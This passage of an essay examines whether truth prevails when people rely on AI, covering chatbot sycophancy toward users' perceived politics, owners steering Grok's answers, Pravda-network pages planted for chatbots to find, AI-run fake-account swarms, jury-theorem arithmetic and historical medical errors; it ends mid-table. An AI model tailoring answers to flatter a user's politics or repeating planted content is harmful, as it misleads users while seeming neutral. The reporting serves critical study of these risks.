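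Political cues in a prompt can change an AI's answer even when the user doesn't ask for agreement. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers led by Sarah Cen asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily during the 2024 American campaign. The same model answered questions about healthcare differently depending on whether the prompt suggested that the user was a Democrat or a Republican. Both answers were often factually accurate, so checking each statement would not reveal the difference. A Democrat and a Republican could each think that a neutral source had confirmed their view.

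This weakens the hopeful argument, because it makes a general-purpose model more like the partisan broadcaster. It also limits what we can learn from the experiments on conspiracy theories. Those conversations reduced false beliefs, but the researchers had told the model to argue against those beliefs. Someone who brings up a conspiracy theory at home gets the model's default response.

### Owners who steer the answers

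An AI company has more direct control over what its users read than a social media company does. As Jang and colleagues put it, social media platforms sort what people say, while AI companies generate the speech themselves. A company can change millions of answers by editing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

The clearest examples involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had promoted. The company said an unauthorised change had caused this and began publishing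 Grok's system prompts.

In July 2025, after Elon Musk complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream media, xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days it was praising Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised. When Grok 4 came out that month, outside testers found that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contested question, although this wasn't in its published instructions.

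These cases also show that steering is imprecise. When The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions, more than half of the answers had moved to the right by July, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Models learn so much from their training text that a few lines of instructions can't easily change everything they say, which makes it somewhat harder for an owner to reverse a broad consensus.

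But people caught the changes to Grok because the edits were clumsy. An owner who trained a model to prefer certain newspapers, or to omit one awkward fact, would leave nothing in the system prompt for users to find. Governments also steer answers. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, avoids questions about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, as Chinese law effectively requires.

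### Pages planted for models to find

Outsiders can also influence an answer by publishing pages for AI systems to pick up. A planted page may end up in a model's training text, or the model may find it while searching the web. Web search is the faster route, since a page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so researchers suspected it was aimed at AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims 33% of the time.

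Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated the disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of the references came in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered, gaps that researchers call *data voids*. On this account, the chatbots cited the network because a search returned little else, and the best remedy is to publish reliable material on those subjects.

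The two results conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had pushed and used some leading prompts, so it measured what happens when somebody asks about the planted subject. Alyukov and colleagues are probably right that this is rare. But a propagandist can look for gaps in reliable coverage, or create one by inventing an event that no reputable outlet has had reason to report on. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) says that its earlier research showed hostile groups influencing chatbots by targeting subjects with little authoritative coverage.

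Bot Mutiny cites NPR's report that American campaigns now use the same method, writing material for chatbots to repeat. Some of the contamination may be accidental, since the errors in the Washington Post's voter guides usually came from other AI-generated websites. Local elections are full of data voids, because there may be one accurate page or none about a candidate for county office.

### Answers in place of judgement

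Even an accurate AI answer can leave people less able to judge the next one. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that when an LLM merges several documents into one fluent text, the reader gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

Their argument relies partly on the view that LLMs track patterns in language and have no access to truth. A reader doesn't need to settle that question, because an answer can be reliable whatever produced it, and encyclopedias have always spared people the work of comparing sources. The better point is that merging sources into a single confident paragraph can hide disagreements that would have made a reader more careful. The inconsistency that the Washington State researchers found would also be a useful warning, but someone who asks only once will never see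 it.

People could recover some of this information by opening the sources, but they seldom do. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed Americans' browsing in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a page with an AI summary and 15% of visits to one without. They clicked a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits. Part of the difference may arise because Google shows summaries mainly for simple questions that need no further reading.

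Many users know that the answers can be wrong. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew Research Center they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But people can only report the errors they notice, and without feedback they are poor at telling a reliable adviser from an unreliable one.

A chatbot could instead teach people to check claims for themselves. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested one that took users through five steps for checking whether an image matched a claim. For example, people had passed off a photograph of a 2020 Amish parade in Ohio as evidence about Pennsylvania voters in 2024. As the title indicates, using the chatbot didn't always improve people's own skills.

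### Which failures competition would correct

Competition between AI companies should reduce the errors that users discover and resent. Someone sent to the wrong polling place by a chatbot will blame it, and so will a lawyer who cites a case it made up. Public audits help by exposing errors that individual users would miss. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that its research led to much more reliable safeguards in Copilot against misinformation about German elections.

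AI companies are under fairly weak commercial pressure to get politics right. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that only about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app concern elections or voting. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, told The Star that AI companies have put mathematics and coding first (*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). Political answers may still improve as a by-product, because a model that reads sources carefully when helping programmers should also read them more carefully when answering voters' questions.

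Market pressure works less well against planted pages. AI companies want to keep them out because they make the product worse, but a user who reads an invented story about a foreign politician will rarely find out it is false, and so has no reason to switch to a rival. Users are also unlikely to notice when an owner steers an AI's answers, unless the steering is as obvious as Grok's. Even then, an owner who cares more about influence than profit may accept losing some customers.

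Competition can make sycophancy worse. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after users complained in public, which shows that people object to crude flattery. Subtler agreement doesn't produce the same complaints, since the people in Rathje's experiments thought the chatbots that agreed with them were the fair ones. Users also tend to prefer a direct answer to a refusal, even when the chatbot has no good source. A hospital can test an AI system on hundreds of cases with known outcomes before buying it. But someone choosing a chatbot to ask about politics mostly has to go by which answers seem best, and agreement makes an answer seem better whether or not it is true.

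## When a community's pooled judgement reaches the truth

People who can't tell a good answer from a pleasing one may still do well as a group, because their separate mistakes can cancel out. The sixth premise, that pooled judgements approach the truth, depends on this. Several theorems support it, but each requires conditions that often fail in everyday life.

### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known of these results, the *jury theorem*, in 1785. It concerns a vote between two answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and the voters' errors are independent, then a larger group's majority is more likely to be right (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018, *Conformity in Scientific Networks*).

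A group's majority can be right more often than any one of its members. If three people are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such people, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average about 61 of them choose the correct answer, and that number usually varies by only about five, so it rarely falls to 50 or below. In a larger group, a much smaller individual advantage is enough. If 10,001 people are each independently right 51% of the time, their majority is also right about 98% of the time.

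When voters do worse than chance, the same arithmetic makes the majority less reliable than a single voter. If each of 101 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 2% of the time. When most people believe in something like phrenology, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. Mill, who had a low opinion of most people's judgement, would have had little reason to trust a majority. The theorem doesn't show which questions people answer better than chance.

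### Errors with a common cause

Voters may also make the same mistake for the same reason, perhaps because they all read one newspaper. Statisticians describe this with the correlation *ρ* (rho) between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone errs identically. The average of *n* correlated estimates is only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent ones. That effective number is

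*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 101 people and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent estimates is 101/21, or about 5. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance by *n*. A correlation of *ρ* multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, because each person shares part of their error with everybody else.

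| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 101 people | Effective number, 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The effective number of independent people cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their judgements, so at a correlation of 0.2 a million people count as at most five independent people. If five independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time.

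Majority votes can do even worse than this, since the formula describes averages. Suppose each of the 101 people has a 45% chance of repeating one shared source, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise judges alone. The correlation is again about 0.2. But the majority nearly always agrees with the source, so it is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single person.

A chatbot that many people consult can lead them to make the same mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In the invented example below, the AI is right 80% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, while people who judge alone are right 60% of the time.

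| People out of 101 who repeat the AI's answer | Average accuracy of one person | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 40 | 68% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Switching to the AI makes each person more accurate but the group less accurate. When 40 of the 101 people repeat the AI's wrong answer, 51 of the other 61 must be right for the majority to be right, and on average only about 37 are.

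The 98% in the first row overstates how accurate groups were before AI, though, because people who never ask a chatbot still share newspapers, teachers and friends. If their errors were already so correlated that their majority was right only 68% of the time, following the AI would make the group more accurate too. Consulting several AI systems would help if they made different mistakes, but their developers train them on much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap.

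### Copying earlier choices

People who start with independent information can still ignore it once they see what others choose. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee described how sensible people who choose one after another can all end up following the first few, which economists call an *information cascade*.

Suppose patients choose in turn between two treatments. Each has a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier patients chose but not their hints. If the first two choose treatment A, the third should choose it too, even with a hint favouring B, because two hints outweigh one. The third's choice therefore reveals nothing about the third's hint, so the fourth patient is in the same position, as is everyone afterwards. The first two hints are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If they disagree, they cancel out and the process starts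 again with the third patient. Patients therefore settle on the worse treatment about 31% of the time (16 out of every 52), however many follow. A secret vote among 101 patients, each following their own hint, would be wrong only 2% of the time.

Cascades like this are fragile. The whole line depends on two hints, and one good public study can overturn it. A wish to fit in may be harder to overcome. Weatherall and O'Connor describe the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in a Vienna maternity clinic where about 10% of patients died of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the clinic next door. In 1847 he made his students wash their hands and deaths fell sharply, but his peers rejected the practice. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, scientists who gain something by acting like their colleagues generally reach the truth less often, even though they share their data honestly,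 and some groups split permanently.

### Whether shared evidence brings agreement

We might expect people's opinions to converge if they all see the same evidence and there is enough of it. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a version of this for two people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their predictions about future observations will almost certainly merge, however far apart they begin, as long as they keep seeing the same data and neither rules out anything the other thinks could happen.

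Suppose Anna is 99% sure that a claim is true and Ben is 99% sure that it is false. They read the same studies, and both think that a study points towards the truth 60% of the time. For each of them, a supporting study multiplies the odds on the claim by 1.5 (60/40), and an opposing study divides them by 1.5. If the claim is true, 100 studies will typically include 60 in favour and 40 against. The surplus of 20 multiplies the odds by about 3,300, which raises Ben's confidence in the claim from 1% to 97%.

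But Ben changes his mind only because he is certain how to read the studies. In 2016 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz examined what happens when people are slightly unsure about this. In a simplified version, Anna and Ben both allow a 5% chance that the whole field is biased, so that studies point to the truth only 40% of the time. A long run of studies that are 60% in favour could then mean either that the claim is true and the field is sound, or that the claim is false and the field is biased. More studies of the same kind can't separate the two, so the evidence can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 19 (95/5). However many studies they read, Ben's confidence in the claim rises only to about 16% and Anna's to about 99.95%.

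This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because Anna and Ben agree that the next study has a 60% chance of favouring the claim and disagree only about whether the claim is true. In this example the disagreement would disappear as the 5% doubt shrank towards zero, but Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz proved that with some kinds of doubt, disagreement remains however small the doubt becomes. Ben needs evidence about the studies themselves, such as an audit of how the researchers collected their data. AI fakes make such doubts more reasonable, which makes agreement harder even among people who look at the same material.

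People may also distrust evidence because of who produced it. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) simulates scientists who share all their results but give less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs are further from their own. The scientists can end up in two stable camps, and the community's beliefs are typically less accurate as a result. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same research, but each side considers the other's work incompetent or corrupt.

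Disagreement can last even without distrust if groups see different parts of the evidence. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute between two old theories of burning. One holds that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and the other that they take up oxygen. Half of the simulated scientists measured gas and half measured weight. When the scientists told each other only what each theory predicted, the gas group went on favouring phlogiston, the wrong theory. When they also said how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

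### When less communication helps

Many of these simulations use a *two-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) explain the usual set-up in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. Doctors know that treatment A works half the time. They also know that a new treatment, B, works either slightly more or slightly less often than A, but they don't know which. In fact, B works more often. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Doctors whose belief is above 50% try B on some patients, and those below 50% stay with A. The doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose again.

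The community can go wrong because only people who use B learn anything about it. If B's early results happen to be bad, every doctor may switch to A. Nobody then produces results that would correct the mistake, and the community stays wrong permanently.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that communities with fewer connections can be more likely to settle on the better treatment, B, though they take longer. If everyone sees every result, one unlucky series can put the whole community off B at once. If each doctor hears from only two others, the bad results spread slowly, and someone is likely to go on testing B until better results come in. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that the advantage appears only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, small trials or little difference between the treatments.

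Zollman's isolated doctors do better because the community keeps testing both options for longer, so his result doesn't mean that people should know less. An AI that gives every researcher the same summary of the evidence could shorten that period by making a promising idea look like a failure to everyone at once. It could also suggest neglected ideas to different researchers, if its developers designed it to.

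### Misleading people with real results

Weatherall and colleagues added policy makers and a propagandist to this set-up. The policy makers run no trials, start out sceptical of the new treatment, and revise their beliefs using results they hear from some of the scientists. The scientists do honest work. The propagandist sees every result and, without inventing any, passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse.

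In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. To see how this can happen, suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, and scientists run 100 trials with ten patients each. In about 26 of these trials, by chance, it will work for fewer than half the patients. The table gives the odds for someone who starts undecided between success rates of 55% and 45%.

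| Trials that the policy maker sees | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| All 100 | About 500 million to 1 that the treatment is better |
| Ten typical trials | About 7 to 1 that it is better |
| Ten typical trials and the 26 unfavourable ones | About 1 million to 1 that it is worse |

This is paltering, because the selection misleads even though every result is real. The policy makers are somewhat naive to treat the propagandist's results as an ordinary sample, since someone who knew how they were chosen would discount them heavily. The policy makers may also count a trial twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar.

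Larger trials give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. In this example, about 26% of trials with ten patients point the wrong way, compared with 13% of trials with 100 patients and fewer than 0.1% of trials with 1,000. Policy makers also did better when they listened to more scientists. But if they listened to a fixed number, adding scientists to the field often made their beliefs worse, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to pass on. A long scientific debate could have the same effect, so the slow communication that protects scientists in Zollman's simulations can harm the public.

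Propagandists who fund their own research can conduct it honestly and still mislead people by publishing only the results that suit them. With 1,000 patients, one large trial would almost certainly favour the better treatment. If the propagandist instead ran 1,000 trials of one patient each, the better treatment would fail in about 450 of them, and the propagandist could publish those and withhold the 550 successes. Journalists can also mislead people, less severely and without meaning to. In a simulation, policy makers accepted the truth more slowly when a journalist reported one result for each side in every round. A chatbot that always gave both sides equal space would probably have a similar effect.

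Weatherall and colleagues built the model to study the American tobacco industry. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. An LLM could now search a whole field at almost no cost for results that suit a propagandist, and write a different pamphlet for each reader. It could just as easily collect all 100 trials for a reader who asked for them, but the reader would first have to know that some were missing.

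### AI systems that learn from beliefs they have influenced

AI companies train models on what people write, people form beliefs partly by asking the models, and companies use some of what people then write to train later models. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this loop using the statistician Morris DeGroot's standard model of social learning. Each person begins with one independent piece of evidence about an unknown quantity. In every round, each person replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, until everyone agrees.

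The group does best when its final belief is the plain average of all the original evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between that average and the group's final belief the *learning gap*. The gap arises because some people have more influence than others, so their evidence counts for too much.

They then add an AI aggregator, which takes a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and reports it back to them. The weights stand for how much each group contributes to the training data. Two rules describe each round:

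- The AI's new output is *k* times its old output plus (1 − *k*) times the current weighted average of people's beliefs. A low *k* means fast retraining.
- A person's new belief is (1 − *b*) times the average belief of those they listen to plus *b* times the AI's output. A high *b* means heavy reliance on the AI.

In this example, two thirds of a society belong to a majority group, and any two people are ten times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. The majority's evidence should get 67% of the influence on the final belief. Without AI it gets 78%, because minority members hear much more from the majority than majority members hear from the minority. The table adds an AI whose training data represents both groups in proportion to their size. The group sizes and connection odds are invented, and the results come from Acemoglu and colleagues' formula.

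| Reliance on the AI (*b*) | Majority's influence, fast retraining (*k* = 0.05) | Majority's influence, slow retraining (*k* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in both groups | 71% | 67% |
| 5% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 86% | 73% |

When both groups rely on the AI equally, it brings the majority's influence closer to 67%, whether it is retrained quickly or slowly. When mainly the minority relies on it, fast retraining moves that influence further from 67% than it was without AI. Minority members quickly replace what they knew with the AI's output, and the AI then retrains on those beliefs, so much of the minority's evidence disappears. A slowly retrained AI still reflects the beliefs people held at the start, when those beliefs were independent.

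Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem shows when a developer can choose training weights that are safe in all such conditions. If retraining is slow enough, a range of weights improves on having no AI, however much each group relies on it and across a wide range of segregation, but no such range exists if retraining is too fast. Fast retraining doesn't always do harm, as the first row of the table shows, but a single bad combination of reliance and segregation is enough for a set of weights to fail the theorem's test.

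The case for slow retraining also depends on a simplification in the model, where all the evidence arrives at the start and an AI loses nothing by being out of date. In reality, an AI that rarely updated would miss new studies and events. The safer lesson is that developers should try to train on evidence that people gathered independently of AI, however often they retrain.

Changing how much weight an AI's training gives the majority and the minority can help or hurt learning. In a society with a two-thirds majority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always increases the learning gap, and the increase grows with segregation. Giving the minority extra weight can help when segregation is moderate, but it overcorrects when segregation is low and can also widen the gap when segregation is very high.

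Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one general AI with several local ones, each trained on the people who know most about a particular topic. The local systems reduce the learning gap on every topic, while any general system does worse than the local ones on at least one. This result follows partly from the assumption that each local system already learns from the right people, whom someone would first have to identify.

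In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, beliefs always settle, and the issue is how far from the ideal they end up. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study the same loop but ask whether errors die out or keep growing. People in their model pass errors to one another and correct some of them, while an AI adds errors of its own and retrains on society's average error.

Suppose people get 40% of their information from AI and 60% from each other, sharing multiplies errors by 1.5 in each round, and people then correct 20% of all errors. If society and the AI start with equal errors, society's errors grow by a factor of 0.8 × (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4), or 1.04, in the first round and keep growing, even if nobody lies. If people correct 30% instead, the factor is 0.91 and errors die out.

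In the model's basic equations, errors grow only if sharing between people magnifies them faster than people correct them. Retraining cannot make errors grow by itself, and its speed affects only how quickly they grow. Bos and Bosi therefore focus on filtering what AI systems put into circulation, and calculate the least filtering that would keep errors from growing. Their equations are an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show when small errors start to grow but not how bad the errors would become.

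### Accounts that only look independent

Someone who wants to mislead a group can pretend to be many independent people. Suppose ten strangers, each right 60% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If they judged separately, the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1. If one person runs all ten accounts, their agreement is no more evidence than that person's answer alone. The odds are then 1.5 to 1 at best, and the agreement is no evidence at all if the person doesn't care about the truth.

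For years, fake accounts tended to post similar things at similar times, and platforms used those similarities to find them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, that AI could remove these similarities. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. Such accounts could join several unrelated communities and make a view seem popular in all of them, so readers would count one operator's opinion many times.

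Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank posts and whether people move to sources they can verify. They also point to a case where fake accounts achieved little. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But people wrote those posts by hand, which limited how many they could produce and how quickly they could adapt.

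Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is still no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running disinformation campaigns at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation. People may use AI just to write posts, or to run many fake personas under their direction. More advanced systems would adjust a campaign with less supervision, and the most advanced would also revise the campaign's goals. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms, because people supply local knowledge and established accounts.

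Most known cases are at the lower levels. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. In August, X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which 200 had posted anti-AI content (TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). A more automated operation sold political influence through more than 100 personas. Candid.Technology reports that the operation used Claude to write the content and to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share a post.

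Faking popularity doesn't always require convincing personas. Before the 2026 midterms, Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of AI-made clips of celebrities seeming to attack Democrats, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). A high view count suggests that many people found a video worth watching, and bots can produce one without writing anything.

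These reports can't show how common such campaigns are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but a company can report only what it catches on its own systems. It would not see an operator who ran an openly available model on a private computer.

DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is also unsettled whether the campaigns change what people believe. The campaigns may not need to change beliefs, however. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed Clemson University researchers who had followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. Russian campaigns now seem to aim more at changing what people talk about than what they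 believe. A rise in searches is evidence that people noticed a story, but they may be checking whether it is true.

Fake consensus can also reach people who never see the fake accounts behind it. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that this minority includes many of the journalists, officials and teachers who shape national debate. A radio presenter may mistake a hundred fake accounts for public opinion and repeat their view to listeners, who can't see the account names or posting histories that might have made them suspicious.

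### How far the models apply to real societies

A theorem's conclusion about pooled judgement is guaranteed only for groups that meet its conditions. A simulation establishes even less, because its results may depend on modelling choices that seemed minor. In one model that Weatherall and O'Connor discuss, people who want to conform still reach the truth in the long run, but in their own model some groups never do. The two models differ in what people share and how well they reason about one another, and real communities differ in these ways too.

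Most models of how opinions spread also leave out arguments. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, observe that the simulated people usually pass on an opinion as a single number, without reasons, and that many models have no correct answer. Such models can explain why a group agrees or splits, but they can't test Mill's idea that discussion favours the truth by letting people examine each other's reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues' model has a correct answer, but the people in it exchange only numbers.

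Weatherall and colleagues make a stronger claim for their model of propaganda, that it describes a process that could really occur. The tobacco industry's own documents are evidence that companies used the strategy. The model helps separate the effect of selective evidence from other reasons governments were slow to act, such as the industry's political donations and the popularity of smoking. It can't be used to estimate how many years of delay the propaganda caused.

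No comparable historical record supports the models of AI retraining. To apply them, researchers would need to measure how much weight different groups give to AI answers, how much of the training data comes from each group, and how much of what people write reflects something an AI told them. The last is especially hard to measure because detectors can estimate how much text on the web came from an AI, but they can't identify a person who read an AI's answer, believed it, and repeated it in their own words.

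## Whether errors are corrected in the end, and in time

A false belief that has taken hold of a whole community may still be temporary. The seventh premise is that people find the remaining errors before making the decisions that depend on them. History has many examples of corrected errors, but we can't learn from it how often correction fails. In two of the best-documented medical cases, correction took decades.

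### Why "eventually" is hard to test

No surviving error can refute the claim that truth wins eventually, because the claim has no deadline. The claim can also be true and still be of little use. Suppose people adopt 100 new errors every year and correct a fixed share of all existing ones. The table shows the long-run results.

| Share of errors corrected each year (invented) | Time until half of a year's errors are gone | Share corrected within four years | Errors in circulation at any time |
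|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 4% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | 34% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 year | 94% | 200 |

In all three rows, people eventually correct every error. But in the first row, about 10,000 errors are uncorrected at any time, and a voter who has to decide within four years will see almost none of the current ones corrected.

We can't learn from history how often truth wins, because we can list only the truths that won. Suppose 100 false beliefs were common in 1900 and people have since corrected 60 of them. We still hold the other 40, so we don't know that they are errors. A historian who lists the mistakes of 1900 will find 60, all corrected, and may conclude that every error gets corrected. The average delay will also look too short, because the list leaves out the errors that have lasted longest. Similarly, Mill's point that people rediscover lost truths relies on the ones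 somebody did rediscover.

This doesn't show that the real rate is low. There is even a bias in the other direction, since historians write about errors that took decades to correct and ignore those that lasted a week.

### Smoking and infant sleep

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century and then rose sharply, especially among men. At first, people put the rise down to better diagnosis or car exhaust. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* describes two German studies, published in 1939 and 1943, that linked lung cancer to smoking by comparing patients with people who didn't have cancer. English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war. In Britain, Ernest Kennaway published statistical evidence against smoking in 1947. It carried little weight, according to *Medicine and the Public*, because people didn't yet see statistical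 correlation as a legitimate way to explain a disease.

Scientists considered the link between smoking and lung cancer proven by 1954 (*Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*). They were persuaded because different kinds of evidence agreed. Researchers first compared patients, then followed healthy people for years and found that smoking 35 cigarettes a day multiplied the risk of dying from lung cancer by 40.

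Official action took longer. In 1954 the tobacco industry began funding research to amplify the remaining sceptics (*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*). In 1960 Australia's health minister released the finding that smoking caused cancer, but said that beyond this "the matter was one for private decision" (*Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60*). Britain's Royal College of Physicians blamed smoking in 1962, and a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General did so in 1964, 25 years after the first German study. Tobacco killed roughly 100 million people in the twentieth century, but nobody can say how many of those deaths the delay caused, since many people kept smoking after they knew the risk.

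The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts lasted for more than three decades, although no industry defended it. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) compared the advice in 83 books and pamphlets with the evidence available at the time. In 1944, a New York pathologist noticed that two thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although babies didn't usually sleep that way. A campaign against the position followed, but ended quickly after a paediatrician covered babies' faces with blankets and found that they still had enough oxygen.

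From 1954 to 1988, many texts recommended that babies sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in 1955 and the front in 1956. Spock later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit, which sounded sensible, but nobody had tested it.

By 1970, two studies had compared babies who died with healthy ones. Their pooled results show that the odds of sudden death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. But nobody pooled them at the time, and the next studies that met the criteria for Gilbert and colleagues' review didn't appear until 1986. Several more followed within a few years, and no text in the review recommended front sleeping after 1988.

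Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a proper review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. This assumes doctors would have acted on two studies whose combined result was very imprecise, since sleeping on the front could plausibly have multiplied the odds of death by anything from 1.15 to 7.5. When they compared sleeping on the front with all other positions together, the evidence wasn't statistically significant until 1986.

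The bad advice also seems to have made its own harm harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk anyway, so front sleeping looked safer than it was while experts recommended it. Babies who slept on their fronts had roughly three times the odds of dying in studies from before the advice changed, and about seven times the odds in later studies.

Personal experience could not have corrected either mistake. Most smokers never get lung cancer, and most babies survive in any position. The dangers showed up only when researchers compared large groups of people, and the false beliefs lasted until doctors took those comparisons seriously.

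### What happens after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They chose fields based on which scientists had died, regardless of who turned out to be right, which avoids part of the selection problem.

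One study identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It compared 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise in papers by non-collaborators was largest among the most cited 1%, at about 38%, and there was no clear change in the number of little-cited ones.

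Most of the growth came from newcomers to the field, who drew on more recent ideas and often didn't cite the dead scientist. The leading scientists don't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judged grant applications to the main American funder in the five years before their deaths, and only three edited journals in that time. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a prominent figure, since the effect was concentrated in fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist.

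This is good evidence that a scientist's prestige affects which ideas get considered, and that this effect can last a whole career. It is weaker evidence for Planck's claim about truth. The newcomers' papers were influential, but most didn't overturn what the field believed, and a highly cited paper can be wrong. Azoulay and colleagues also cite earlier research that found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. When the evidence is overwhelming, most established scientists apparently do change their minds.

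### Where feedback is cheap and quick

People tend to correct their errors when they get feedback they can't explain away. How soon that happens varies widely by subject, though subjects can be ranked only roughly.

| Kind of claim | What tests it | Usual delay | How people can explain away a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
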